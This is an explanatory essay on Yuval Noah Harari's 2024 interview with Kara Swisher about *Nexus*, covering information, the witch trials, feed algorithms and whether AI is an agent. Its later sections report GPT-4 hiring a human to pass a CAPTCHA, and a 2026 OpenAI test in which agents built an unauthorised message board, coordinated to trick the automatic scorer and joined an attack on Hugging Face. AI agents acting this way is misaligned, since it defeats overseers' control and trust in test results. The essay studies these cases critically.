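# Yuval Noah Harari's 2024 interview with Kara Swisher on Nexus and AI

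## What was the interview, and what was Harari's book about?

On 1 October 2024 the technology journalist Kara Swisher interviewed the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari on stage in San Francisco about his book *Nexus*, published that September. In the book, Harari traces how people have used stories, documents and computers to organise themselves in large numbers, and asks what will happen as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over part of that work. Swisher published an edited recording of the interview on 14 October as an episode of her podcast, *On with Kara Swisher*.

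### The recordings

City Arts & Lectures, a San Francisco series of public conversations, hosted the interview at the Sydney Goldstein Theater. The event page, City Arts & Lectures' *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), lists a 7:30 pm start and a broadcast on the public radio station KQED five days later. The series released its own podcast of the talk on the day of the broadcast, and that episode, City Arts & Lectures' *Yuval Harari in conversation with Kara Swisher* (2024), lasts 1 hour 21 minutes. Swisher's episode, On with Kara Swisher's *Yuval Noah Harari on AI & the Future of Information* (2024), lasts 1 hour 3 minutes, including her introduction and several ad breaks, so she cut more than 18 minutes of the talk. Harari posted a video of about 80 minutes on his YouTube channel.

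Most of what Swisher cut came from the audience's questions. Video Highlight's *Kara Swisher & Yuval Noah Harari on Tech Bros, Witches & the Information Flood*, a software-generated outline of Harari's video, summarizes them. Someone asked how much responsibility falls on individuals. Harari put most of it on governments and large companies, but he also recommended an "information diet". He thinks information, like food, was once scarce and is now mass-produced in excess, so people should take in less and spend longer digesting it. Another question was about a future in which every person or group runs its own AI agents. Harari compared the arrival of these agents to immigration, because they will change the job market and bring their own ways of thinking.

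The longer recording also includes a story from the main conversation that is not in the podcast. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, by hiring a human through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

The available transcript of Swisher's episode is also machine-generated. Metacast, the podcast app that publishes it, warns of inaccuracies, which are easy to find. The transcript doesn't identify the speakers, and it gives the title of Harari's second book, *Homo Deus*, as "homodeias". The exact words are often unclear, though the meaning is nearly always plain.

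### The two speakers

Harari was born in 1976, took his doctorate at Oxford and lectures in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He began as a specialist in medieval and military history. *Sapiens*, a history of the whole human species first published in 2011, made him famous. In it he credits human dominance to our ability to cooperate flexibly in very large numbers, which he thinks we owe to shared stories. In *Homo Deus* he turned to the future and warned that better information technology might take power away from people instead of giving them more. He told Swisher that *Nexus* continues from where those two books ended.

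Swisher reported on the technology industry for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, founded the All Things Digital conference and the news site Recode, and co-hosts a second podcast, *Pivot*. She published her memoir, *Burn Book*, earlier in 2024. She and Harari had spoken on stage before, with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, about how machines and humans make decisions. She knows many technology founders and chief executives personally, and much of what she contributed that evening was stories about arguing with them.

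The same people had made a favourite of Harari, which added tension to the interview. In her introduction, Swisher quoted the historian Daniel Immerwahr, whose essay *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* had just appeared in The Atlantic. Immerwahr (2024) wrote that Harari is to the technology chief executive "what David Foster Wallace once was to the Williamsburg hipster", the author one is expected to have on the shelf. When Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, testified to Congress by video in 2020, viewers counted two of Harari's books among the six titles on the shelf behind him. Bill Gates had endorsed *Sapiens*, and Mark Zuckerberg had promoted it.

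Immerwahr explained Harari's appeal by calling him "Silicon Valley's ideal of what a chatbot should be", a man who goes through libraries, finds the patterns and reduces history to bullet points. Harari himself worried about the attention. In a 2018 New York Times profile, he suggested that executives might like him so much because his message did not threaten them.

Swisher suspected that *Nexus* would end tech executives' enthusiasm for Harari, and near the end of the interview she asked him how they were taking it. He expected them to like it less than *Sapiens*. The public evidence since then points mostly the other way. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, endorsed the book as "deeply important". The 2025 paperback adds praise from the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee and from Gates, who had always thought more information was a good thing and now says of Harari, "I would basically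 say he's right and I was wrong." Publishers choose which praise to print, and an endorsement doesn't commit anyone to anything, but these are some of the people whose industry Harari describes as a danger, and they do not seem to have taken offence.

### Why a clever species endangers itself

Harari's *Nexus* starts from the question "If we Sapiens are so wise, why are we so self-destructive?" On stage, he asked more bluntly why humans are so stupid if we are so smart. People have reached the moon and deciphered DNA, but he said they are also on the verge of destroying themselves through ecological collapse, nuclear war or AI.

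One old answer is that human nature is to blame. In the Greek myth, Phaethon insists on driving the chariot of the sun and loses control of the horses. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Harari objects that both tales show one person acquiring enormous power and abusing it. He says nobody acquires power like that, because power comes from large numbers of people working together. The question is therefore how a large group of fairly ordinary people comes to do something terrible. He points out that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths, yet millions of them voted for Hitler.

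Harari blames bad information, rather than human nature, for people's bad decisions. "If you give good people bad information, they will make bad decisions," he told Swisher.

It's a good line, but it is looser than the argument in the book. Harari himself writes there that political leaders do not lack information about climate change or weapons of mass destruction, and that they carry on regardless. That example would count against him if "bad information" meant only wrong or missing facts, but he also means the stories and loyalties that hold a group together and determine which facts its members act on. Human nature still plays a part, because he also holds that evolution gave *Homo sapiens* the aptitude to tell fictional stories, believe them and be moved by them. A critic could fairly reply that a built-in weakness for stories is itself a flaw in our nature. Still, Harari's emphasis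 on information gives people something to work on, since they can redesign a newspaper or a court far sooner than a brain.

The wider meaning depends on Harari's unusual definition of information as "whatever connects different points into a network". Information in this sense may describe the world correctly, wrongly, or not at all, whereas most people think of it as an attempt to describe the world that succeeds when it is true and fails when it is false. A marching song, for example, is neither true nor false, but it keeps soldiers in step. Astrology is false, but for centuries Roman emperors consulted astrologers before making decisions.

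Harari uses "information network" to mean people, and now machines, connected by the exchange of stories, documents and data. Churches, states and markets are all examples. Stories matter so much because a person can maintain close bonds with a few hundred others at most, and a typical chimpanzee community has only 20 to 60 members. The Catholic Church's roughly 1.4 billion members are strangers connected by a story they all know. Harari argues that there is no upper limit to how many people a story can connect.

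Harari's best illustration is a story he first tells as fact and later corrects. He opens the first chapter with Cher Ami, an army pigeon that flew through German fire in October 1918 with a message from an American battalion. The battalion was trapped behind enemy lines, and its own artillery was shelling it by mistake. The message stopped the barrage, and the wounded bird became a national hero. In the second chapter, Harari corrects most of this account. The historian Frank Blazich found in 2021 that headquarters had learned the battalion's position about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived, and that the pigeon may not have been Cher Ami. By then, the legend had long since improved the public image of the army's Pigeon Service and drawn patriots to see the stuffed bird at the Smithsonian, and even survivors of the battalion had come to accept the popular version.

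### Truth and order

Harari returned to the same subject in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), where Ezra Klein, the New York Times podcaster, introduced him as a writer with really one major topic, cooperation. In the conversation with Swisher, Harari said that large-scale cooperation takes two things that are in tension. The group has to know some truth about the world, or its medicines won't work. It also has to keep order among thousands or millions of strangers. In Harari's account, the Bible explains epidemics badly, as punishment for sin, but has still bound billions of people together. When COVID-19 came, however, the Church relied on science for hygiene, and the pope advised people to isolate themselves and not to gather for prayer.

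When the two needs conflict, Harari thinks fiction usually has the advantage. A storyteller can make a fiction as simple and flattering as listeners want, while an honest account has to follow the facts, some of which will be complicated or painful. He also doesn't expect falsehood alone to bring down a society. Nazi ideas about race and Stalinist ideas about class were delusions, but he thinks they helped tens of millions of people act in unison. The Axis powers came close to winning the Second World War, and Stalin was among its victors.

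The claim describes a tendency, and Harari himself gives a counterexample. Some 600 million people watched the first moon landing in 1969, and the true pictures on their screens brought them together too. A harder problem is that he uses the word "fiction" for money, companies and brands as well as for conspiracy theories. A banknote works because everyone accepts it, which does not require them to believe anything untrue, but the lie that a racial enemy is plotting against the nation works only on people it deceives. Plenty of evidence shows that societies run on conventions like money. That evidence does not show that lies hold a society together better than truth would, and Harari bases this stronger claim chiefly on the two dictatorships.

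### Owners and machines

The first third of the conversation followed the book fairly closely, from the opening question to the printing press and the European witch hunts. Swisher then turned to social media platforms and who should be held responsible for what they spread. They next discussed trust in democracies, AI as something that makes decisions by itself, the trouble it could cause dictators, and how the world might divide into separate spheres of information. They finished with regulation, Harari's worst and best cases for the future, and the state of mind of the people building AI.

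Swisher and Harari agreed on a good deal, but they kept blaming different things. Swisher blamed a small number of owners, whom she variously described as arrogant, narcissistic or ignorant of history. She recalled an interview in which she pressed Zuckerberg to remove the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones from Facebook, and he changed the subject to Holocaust deniers, who in his view did not mean to lie. She also cited a New York Times check of more than 170 posts that Elon Musk made within a week on X, which he owns. Almost a third were false, misleading or lacking context.

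Harari agreed that the owners "probably pose the bigger danger" today. In the long run he expects the machines to become the larger problem, because AI can make decisions and come up with ideas that its makers did not foresee. His example was the algorithms that choose what social media users see. Executives set them to increase engagement, which is the attention users give a platform, measured in clicks, shares, replies and time spent. By trial and error the algorithms found that outrage increased it most. Harari thinks most of the executives neither anticipated the damage to public trust nor wanted it.

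Swisher did not accept the excuse. She said they should have anticipated it, and that doing so wasn't very hard. When Facebook showed her its live video service before launch, she asked what would happen if somebody broadcast a murder or a suicide, and an employee there told her she was a bummer. Her story weakens Harari's example. If a visiting reporter could foresee trouble in one meeting, the platforms' failures look as much like ordinary negligence as like a machine surprising its makers. The story has less bearing on his forecast, which concerns systems far more capable than a recommendation algorithm of the 2010s.

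Swisher and Harari differed again at the end, over the executives' character. Harari said that many of those he had met were deeply worried about AI and would like to slow down, but believed they couldn't because a less scrupulous company or country would then win the race. Swisher had heard this argument from Zuckerberg, who presented it as a choice between himself and Xi Jinping, and she asked whether those were the only options. Harari thought there were more, but he took the argument seriously. He said he "wouldn't write them off so quickly" and did not see the people who made it as Hollywood villains.

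## Does more information bring people closer to the truth?

Harari thinks more information does not bring people closer to the truth, because true accounts are harder to produce than invented ones. Researching, gathering evidence and checking facts takes time and money, whereas an inventor can write down whatever comes to mind. Fiction can also be simpler and less painful than the truth. He argued on On with Kara Swisher that most information is therefore not true, and that the truth tends to get lost among it unless somebody helps it stand out.

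Harari's point about cost explains why there is so much false material, but not why anyone believes it. To explain belief, he relies on readers' taste for simple and flattering claims, which is strongest where a mistake does the reader little harm. People want a train timetable to be accurate because they could miss their train if it is wrong, whereas a false belief about a neighbour's secret crimes harms the neighbour.

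A flood of information can also lower the share that is true while increasing the amount of truth a person can find. Whether people end up better informed then depends on how they search and what they are shown. Swisher contrasted Google's search engine, which she thinks was designed for speed, context and accuracy, with social media designed for virality.

### Printing and the witch trials

Harari's main example is the history of printing. He often hears in Silicon Valley that printing caused the scientific revolution, so today's technology will cause another. He objects that about 200 years passed between Gutenberg's press in the mid-15th century and the flourishing of science under Newton and Leibniz in the mid-17th. In between, Europe went through its worst religious wars and witch hunts. He promised to explain to Swisher how printing had enabled the wars, but went straight on to the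 witches, so his argument depends on the witch hunts.

In Harari's account, medieval Europeans believed in witches without fearing them much. Then a small group began to claim that witches belonged to a worldwide conspiracy led by Satan, with agents in every village. One member, the Dominican friar and inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, started a witch hunt in the Alps, but church authorities expelled him. He took revenge by publishing the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), a manual for identifying and killing witches. Harari traces QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a Satanic elite, directly back to this book.

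The outline of the story is right, but *The Hammer of Witches* (Mackay, 2009), an English translation of the manual, portrays Kramer as less eccentric. The bishop of Brixen did tell him to leave the diocese in February 1486, after his case against eight women in Innsbruck collapsed. But the bishop put it diplomatically, and the *Malleus* mentions the bishop in friendly terms. Kramer's superiors continued to trust him with important work. The *Malleus* was on sale by the end of 1486.

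Most of the *Malleus* comes from three earlier Dominican writers, and its passage on why women take to sorcery is also borrowed, so its contents did not come mainly from what Harari calls Kramer's "deranged imagination". Mackay traces the idea of a Satanic sect to four works written within about a decade of the 1430s, before Gutenberg printed anything. Printing spread this existing theory beyond a small circle of clergy.

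The 200 years are an exaggeration. Newton and Leibniz were small children in 1650, but Copernicus had published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543, and Galileo had published his first discoveries with the telescope in 1610. *Das bayerische Hexenmandat (1611)*, from German History in Documents and Images, dates the main German wave of witch trials from the 1570s to the 1660s. Science and witch-hunting therefore developed during the same period. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had to defend his mother against a charge of witchcraft.

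That wave also began almost ninety years after the *Malleus*, which complicates the story. Mackay attributes the later frenzy to other authors, such as Jean Bodin and Martin del Rio, though he thinks they succeeded only because Kramer's book had already changed how educated people understood sorcery.

Harari's best-known comparison is between the *Malleus* and Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres*. He told Swisher the manual's story of a witch who keeps stolen penises in a bird's nest, and joked that one could see why it sold a few more copies than Copernicus's book. Wink's (2025) blog post about *Nexus*, *Information has no essential link to truth*, repeats the comparison. Neither gives sales figures, but the number of editions supports the comparison, since by 1620 printers had issued the *Malleus* close to thirty times and Copernicus's book three times.

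It is less clear what the comparison proves. Copernicus wrote technical astronomy for the few people who could follow it, and those few were enough for his book to have influence. Mackay writes that one reason educated Europeans stopped believing in the Satanic conspiracy was the gradual collapse of the old picture of the heavens, which began with Copernicus's book.

### The Pappenheimers

Harari also described the Pappenheimers, a family tried in Munich in 1600. Interrogators tortured the ten-year-old son until he incriminated his mother, and the authorities executed the whole family.

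The case is real, and Harari gets its worst details right. Paulus and Anna Gämperl were beggars and odd-jobbers in their late fifties. Paulus emptied privies, and "Pappenheimer" was the local name for someone who did that work, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Pappenheimer Family*. Executioners burned the couple and their two elder sons in July while the youngest, Hansel, had to watch. He was executed in a second round that November. The historian Behringer, in *Scheiternde Hexenprozesse* ("Failing Witch Trials"), counts eleven people executed and a twelfth who died during interrogation.

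The family's troubles began with an ordinary criminal accusation, when a thief claimed without evidence that they had murdered seven pregnant women. Normally the authorities would have jailed such people for a while and then expelled them from the territory, but official fear of witches was near its height.

The way the case ended matters more for Harari's argument. Under torture, the prisoners named about 400 other people as witches. The rules the Munich court followed, which came largely from a treatise by Peter Binsfeld, an assistant bishop of Trier, required it to try them all. Instead, officials got the condemned to withdraw their accusations shortly before they died, and then freed the suspects still in Bavarian prisons. Behringer wonders, while admitting that this is speculation, whether the councillors had worked out how many people 400 suspects would name if twelve had named 400.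 *The Pappenheimer Family* offers a more worldly reason, that the remaining suspects had influential friends. The government used the press too, hurrying out pamphlets to defend its case.

### Did the manual spread the trials?

A single case cannot show that printing spread persecution. Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) looked for the effect in data on 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679. About a quarter of the cities ever held a witch trial. The researchers modelled when cities held their first trial and compared this with when and where 28 editions of the *Malleus* were published.

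A city was more likely to hold its first trial when printers had recently published more editions of the manual. When the number of editions in the previous ten years rose from the average of about one to nearly three, the odds of a first trial rose by about 30%. The odds were still very low, since few cities held a first trial in any given year. Recent trials elsewhere also raised the odds, but only if they were nearby. Cities with many trading partners were more likely to hold a first trial too.

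The researchers accounted for other explanations. Recent battles between Catholics and Protestants were associated with more first trials, although battles close to a city were associated with fewer. Unusual weather in the growing season, which might have made hungry people look for someone to blame, had no detectable effect. Self-governing "free and imperial" cities had nearly six times the odds of a first trial that other cities had, while members of the Hanseatic League, a northern trading alliance, had 82% lower odds.

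The result for printing is weaker than the 30% suggests. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so it only compares one period with another, and anything else that became more common in the same years could produce the pattern. A city's distance from the presses would be a sharper test, and it made no difference. The researchers reasonably point out that books travel, and they call the association modest. They doubt that printers were simply meeting a demand for persecution, because only five of the nine cities that printed the manual held any trials. The evidence fits Harari's view that printing aided the hunts without causing them, but it shows the influence of neighbouring courts more clearly than that of the book.

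### Did science need the press?

Steven Poole, reviewing *Nexus* in the Guardian, objected that science needed print to accumulate results. Poole is surely right. Harari told Swisher that the press "enabled" the witch hunts but did not cause them, yet about science he stressed only that the press did not cause it. The press enabled both, and it also helped the witch-hunters' critics. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of people about to burn for witchcraft, published an attack on the trials, saying he did not believe any of those people had been guilty.

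Harari can accept all this and still argue that more information alone is not enough for progress, because science may have needed both printing and something else.

Poole's other complaint was that hardly anyone holds the "naive view" Harari attacks, in which more information leads to truth. The Economist's *The information wars are about to get worse, Yuval Noah Harari argues* points to a possible exception in John Milton, whose *Areopagitica* of 1644 defended a free press with the words "Let Truth and falsehood grapple". But even Milton admitted that a free press would publish errors, and he thought bad ideas would spread without one anyway. Gates says he used to hold the naive view.

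Few people would defend the view that more information brings people closer to the truth if it were stated plainly, but they often assume it when they talk about connecting the world. Swisher said Zuckerberg had used the word "community" with her many times.

### Self-correcting mechanisms

Harari credits the scientific revolution to institutions that learned to sift this printed matter. Unlike a commercial printer, a scientific publisher has to ask whether a book is true as well as whether it will sell, and over time scientists built procedures for finding out. An editor sends a paper to other specialists, who look for mistakes. If it passes, other researchers can repeat the experiment after publication and make a name for themselves by showing that the result was wrong.

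Harari calls arrangements like this self-correcting mechanisms, rules or institutions that let a network find and fix its own errors. Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) notes that he treats democracy the same way, since citizens with access to information can vote out a government that has gone wrong. He contrasts both with totalitarian states, which put order before admitting mistakes, and with religious institutions that regard their holy book as infallible.

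The *Malleus* is a problem for anyone who simply trusts institutions, because respected ones approved it. Pope Innocent VIII had issued a bull in 1484 supporting Kramer and his fellow inquisitor Jacob Sprenger, which took most of its wording from Kramer's petition. In May 1487, theologians at the University of Cologne, one of the most prestigious faculties in Germany, read the book and endorsed it. The Holy Roman Empire made witchcraft a capital crime in its legal code of 1532. Courts run by educated men following written procedures then ordered much of the killing.

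The endorsement from the Cologne theologians certified that the book agreed with Church teaching. It looks a little like peer review, but nobody had checked whether witches did what Kramer said they did. The trials could not test this, because people under torture told their interrogators what they wanted to hear.

Courts did have one rough safeguard. Under the Roman law that many of them followed, a suspect who endured two sessions of torture without confessing had to go free. The rule was brutal, but it gave courts a way to discover that they had accused the wrong person. Mackay explains that Kramer was impatient with this rule because he thought witches could make themselves immune to pain, and that he argued judges should convict on conjecture instead. His campaign therefore also attacked a mechanism, though a fairly weak one, for correcting errors. During the great hunts, courts treated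 witchcraft as an exceptional crime, exempt from the usual protections.

For Harari, a strong self-correcting mechanism gives people inside an institution a reason to look for its errors and lets them challenge even its central beliefs. His example in *Nexus* is Dan Shechtman, an Israeli chemist who in 1982 saw a crystal with a pattern described in textbooks as impossible. The head of his laboratory asked him to leave the research group, and the double Nobel laureate Linus Pauling ridiculed him. But other laboratories could test his claim. They repeated his finding, and in 2011 he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

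The witch courts also eventually corrected themselves to some extent. In a Bavarian case that Behringer describes, an old peasant woman killed herself in prison after harsh torture, and in 1608 a commission sharply criticised how officials had handled her trial. Behringer argues that failures like this pushed judges and scholars towards milder procedures and towards distinguishing folk magic from a pact with the devil. This rethinking began well before the Enlightenment, which usually gets the credit. It supports Harari's belief in correction, though the process was very slow.

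### Editors and algorithms

Harari worries that social media companies have handed this sifting to algorithms set to increase engagement, regardless of what is true. He told Swisher that news editors were among the first workers whose job was completely automated. The job used to be powerful. Jean-Paul Marat shaped the French Revolution from a newspaper, and Lenin and Mussolini were both editors before they were dictators. In a passage from *Nexus* that Australian Book Review quotes, Harari writes that the algorithms ranked an hour of lies or hatred above ten minutes of truth or compassion.

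Marat and Mussolini are odd examples for Harari's argument. Both stirred up plenty of hatred without any software, so having a human editor is clearly no guarantee against it. He needs to show that ranking by engagement makes the problem worse, and researchers have now tested parts of that claim.

Milli and colleagues (2025), in *PNAS Nexus*, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for about 800 users in early 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. This is good evidence for Harari's claim that optimising for engagement favours outrage. However, more than half of the political posts in the chronological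 feed also expressed anger, and those came from accounts users had chosen to follow.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, tested whether such posts change how people feel. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). For ten days, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. Volunteers who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small for any one person but large for ten days, since the researchers compare it with roughly three years of change in the American population. The experiment cannot show whether the effect would last or keep growing.

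In a longer experiment in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views became more conservative on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably, which counts against the simplest version of Harari's story, in which seeing outrageous content makes people hate each other.

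He could find more support in what the algorithm promoted. It moved posts by traditional news media, which still have editors, down the feed and moved conservative content up. None of the three experiments was designed to measure whether users came to believe more falsehoods, so they are better evidence about his claims on outrage than about his claim on truth. But the *Nature* experiment found an effect that would make errors harder to correct. People who switched from the algorithm back to the chronological feed showed no matching change in their opinions, apparently because they kept following the activists the algorithm had introduced them to.

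## Is AI an agent rather than a tool?

In On with Kara Swisher, Harari called AI the first technology in history that can potentially "make decisions and invent new ideas by itself". He concluded that AI systems are agents, whereas all earlier inventions were tools. In July 2026 he illustrated the difference to El País with a knife, which cannot decide whether its owner will murder someone or cut a salad. An AI weapon on a drone could decide which of two buildings to crash into, and he thinks it could also invent a weapon nobody had heard of.

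One part of this claim can be true of a system without the others. A thermostat makes decisions of a sort without ever having an idea. A chess program finds moves its programmers would never have thought of, but they can still switch it off. Harari links the parts by saying that a system only counts as AI if it can learn and change by itself, and that this makes it very difficult to anticipate and control. His warning depends mostly on the inference from "hard to anticipate" to "hard to control", which is also the easiest one to doubt.

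Harari takes "AI" to stand for "alien intelligence". He thinks the word "artificial" misleads people because it suggests an artefact, and people assume they can control their artefacts. By "alien" he means that these systems process information and reach decisions in ways unlike a human's. Swisher objected that the systems run on information people gave them. Harari agreed, but said that people eat plants and animals and still create things that plants and animals can't. He expects the first AI creations to resemble ours and later ones to grow stranger. In a passage from *Nexus* that Swisher read aloud, he predicts that armies, religions and markets will gain millions of AI members that make decisions a human would be unlikely to think of.

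Swisher pointed out that the industry uses "agentic" for something much friendlier. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, whom she had recently interviewed, used it for AI that would teach you, help with your health and ultimately take actions on your behalf. Harari thought this usage supported his point, since you can't anticipate an agentic teacher's decisions and ideas. But "agent" can mean someone who acts for a client, as an estate agent does, or, in philosophy, anyone who acts on their own reasons. Suleyman was promising something like the first kind. Software could constantly surprise its users and still be that kind of agent, if the surprises served what they wanted.

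### AI bureaucrats

Harari credits Hollywood with drawing attention to AI long before anyone else, but he thinks films like *The Terminator* taught people to fear a robot revolt and so made them complacent when no robots came. He expects AI to gain power through "AI bureaucrats", systems that make decisions inside institutions. He told Swisher that a lawyer dropped in the savanna is much weaker than a lion, but inside a bureaucracy the same lawyer can have more power than all the lions in the world. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from around the book's launch, he added that this lawyer may know corporate tax law and be unable to bake a cookie, so a narrow intelligence is enough if it can work the bureaucracy.

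Harari says millions of AI bureaucrats are already at work, deciding who gets a loan or a job. These systems are very different from the ones he worries about. A credit-scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the bank decides what score is good enough. The model also doesn't invent anything, so by Harari's own definition it is closer to a tool, even though it can do an applicant real harm and the bank may be unable to explain its mistakes.

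His more serious example is from the war in Gaza. He told Swisher that Israelis were having a huge debate about AI's role in choosing bombing targets, and that he wasn't sure who was right. He then said that humans pull the trigger but the AIs are "calling the shots", a stronger claim than his uncertainty justifies. He was more careful with Noema, where he described two camps. One believes the army bombs what the AI tells it to, with very little human review. The other believes the AI points out buildings nobody had thought to check, and analysts then examine the evidence thoroughly. He suspected that practice had varied over the course of the war.

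The best-known report for the first camp came from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were merely tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

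If the officers' account is right, the machine made most of the decisions in practice, even though a human formally made each one. This supports Harari's view that AI can take over decisions without anybody rebelling or even breaking a rule. But human commanders would still have decided how long a review should last and how many errors to accept.

Harari also thinks dictators have special reason to fear AI. He told Swisher that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated many of them. An AI seeking power in a democracy would have to deal with many separate institutions, and he wondered how it would cope with the Senate filibuster. In a dictatorship it would only have to manipulate one very paranoid person, and he thinks paranoid people are usually the easiest to manipulate.

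His example, the emperor Tiberius, only partly supports his point. Tiberius let the commander of his guard, Sejanus, gain enormous power, but then had him executed. A ruler who trusts nobody might not trust a machine either. Harari also told Noema about a hypothesis that AI could help dictatorships. Soviet planners failed partly because no group of people could process a whole country's information in one place, and AI might be able to. He doubts this would end well, because the AI would make mistakes and a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them. AI could still strengthen dictatorships in general while making each dictator less safe.

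### New ideas

Steven Poole objected in his 2024 Guardian review that no chatbot had created new ideas. Harari's favourite evidence that AI can create them is Google's Go-playing program, AlphaGo. He told El País that it beat a Go champion in 2016 by inventing a new way to play. Go players agree that some of its moves were startling, and they have studied them ever since. But AlphaGo is not a chatbot, and Go is a closed game with fixed rules and a clear winner, so Poole could accept the example and keep his objection.

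He couldn't keep it now, because on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining a square grid of numbers into a single number, with formulas that look almost alike. Computers can compute the determinant quickly even for a large grid, but the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications will give the permanent.

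Nine days later Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, and the counterexample shows that at least one does not. According to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it. Mathematicians had looked for an answer for decades, so the argument seems to count as a "new idea" in any reasonable sense.

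The proofs give less support to Harari's claim about control. Mathematicians had posed both problems long before, and proof-checking software confirmed both results. Nobody at Anthropic needed to foresee the counterexample to verify it. People can use an idea they could never have anticipated if they have a reliable check like this, but most decisions about loans, jobs or wars have no such check.

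### Acting without instructions

The best evidence that AI can take important steps nobody planned comes from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a very hard cybersecurity test and meant them to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A later investigation by the evaluation organisation METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had worked out how to communicate on a message board that nobody had authorised.

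The agents used the board to help one another cheat. One of them, with a larger computing budget than most, directed a good part of the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that they most often took part to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

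OpenAI clearly didn't want this, but the agents hadn't really chosen a purpose of their own. People had set them a test, and they found an unforeseen way to pass it. The feed algorithms Harari describes, whose goal was engagement, did the same on a smaller scale. Both cases show machines choosing the means to a goal, but not choosing their ultimate goals.

Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts at the test to gather information for the others, which fits this reading less well. They may simply have followed another agent's request as readily as they would a user's. Even so, they put the group's success, a goal no human had set, ahead of the task OpenAI had given them.

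A harmful way of reaching a harmless goal is still harmful, so the distinction between means and ends offers little comfort. It matters more for deciding what to fix. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, because the weaknesses lay more in the engineering around the agents than in their goals. He would rather read about it in something like an air-crash report than in a story of agents "giddy with excitement". FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to produce. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, was more alarmed and called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

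The engineering clearly failed, but unlike a crashing aeroplane, the agents were searching for a way through it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

The message board also bears on Harari's claim that AI learns and changes by itself. Developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before releasing it, so in one sense the model stops learning. The agents got around this by writing things down, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. When the agent that started the board was running short of computing budget, it handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The group's abilities therefore changed from day to day, even if no individual model did.

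### Who holds the controls?

The fullest case against Harari's picture is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species with a will of its own. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though both transformed society, so the label doesn't mean they think AI is unimportant.

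*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power. It argues that humans became powerful by using tools, not through raw intelligence, so an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to. The paper lists many ways to keep AI in check besides having a human approve each action. An organisation can audit and monitor a system, give it only the access its job requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises the paper as expecting that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

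Harari's example of a lawyer fits this argument well. Lawyers are powerful because courts accept their filings, and a court can also disbar them. If an AI bureaucrat gets its power from an institution, the people who run that institution can presumably take some of it back.

Harari argues that nobody will be able to shut AI down once AI bureaucrats are everywhere. Companies imagine pulling the plug on one malfunctioning system, he told Noema, but nobody could have pulled the plug on the Industrial Revolution, and nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies at once. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an objection posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan himself foresees chief executives leaving most of a company's big decisions to AI. Such an executive could overrule the AI at any time, much as an officer with 20 seconds to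 decide could reject a target. By December 2026, the worry had also appeared in Time's opinion pages, where Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

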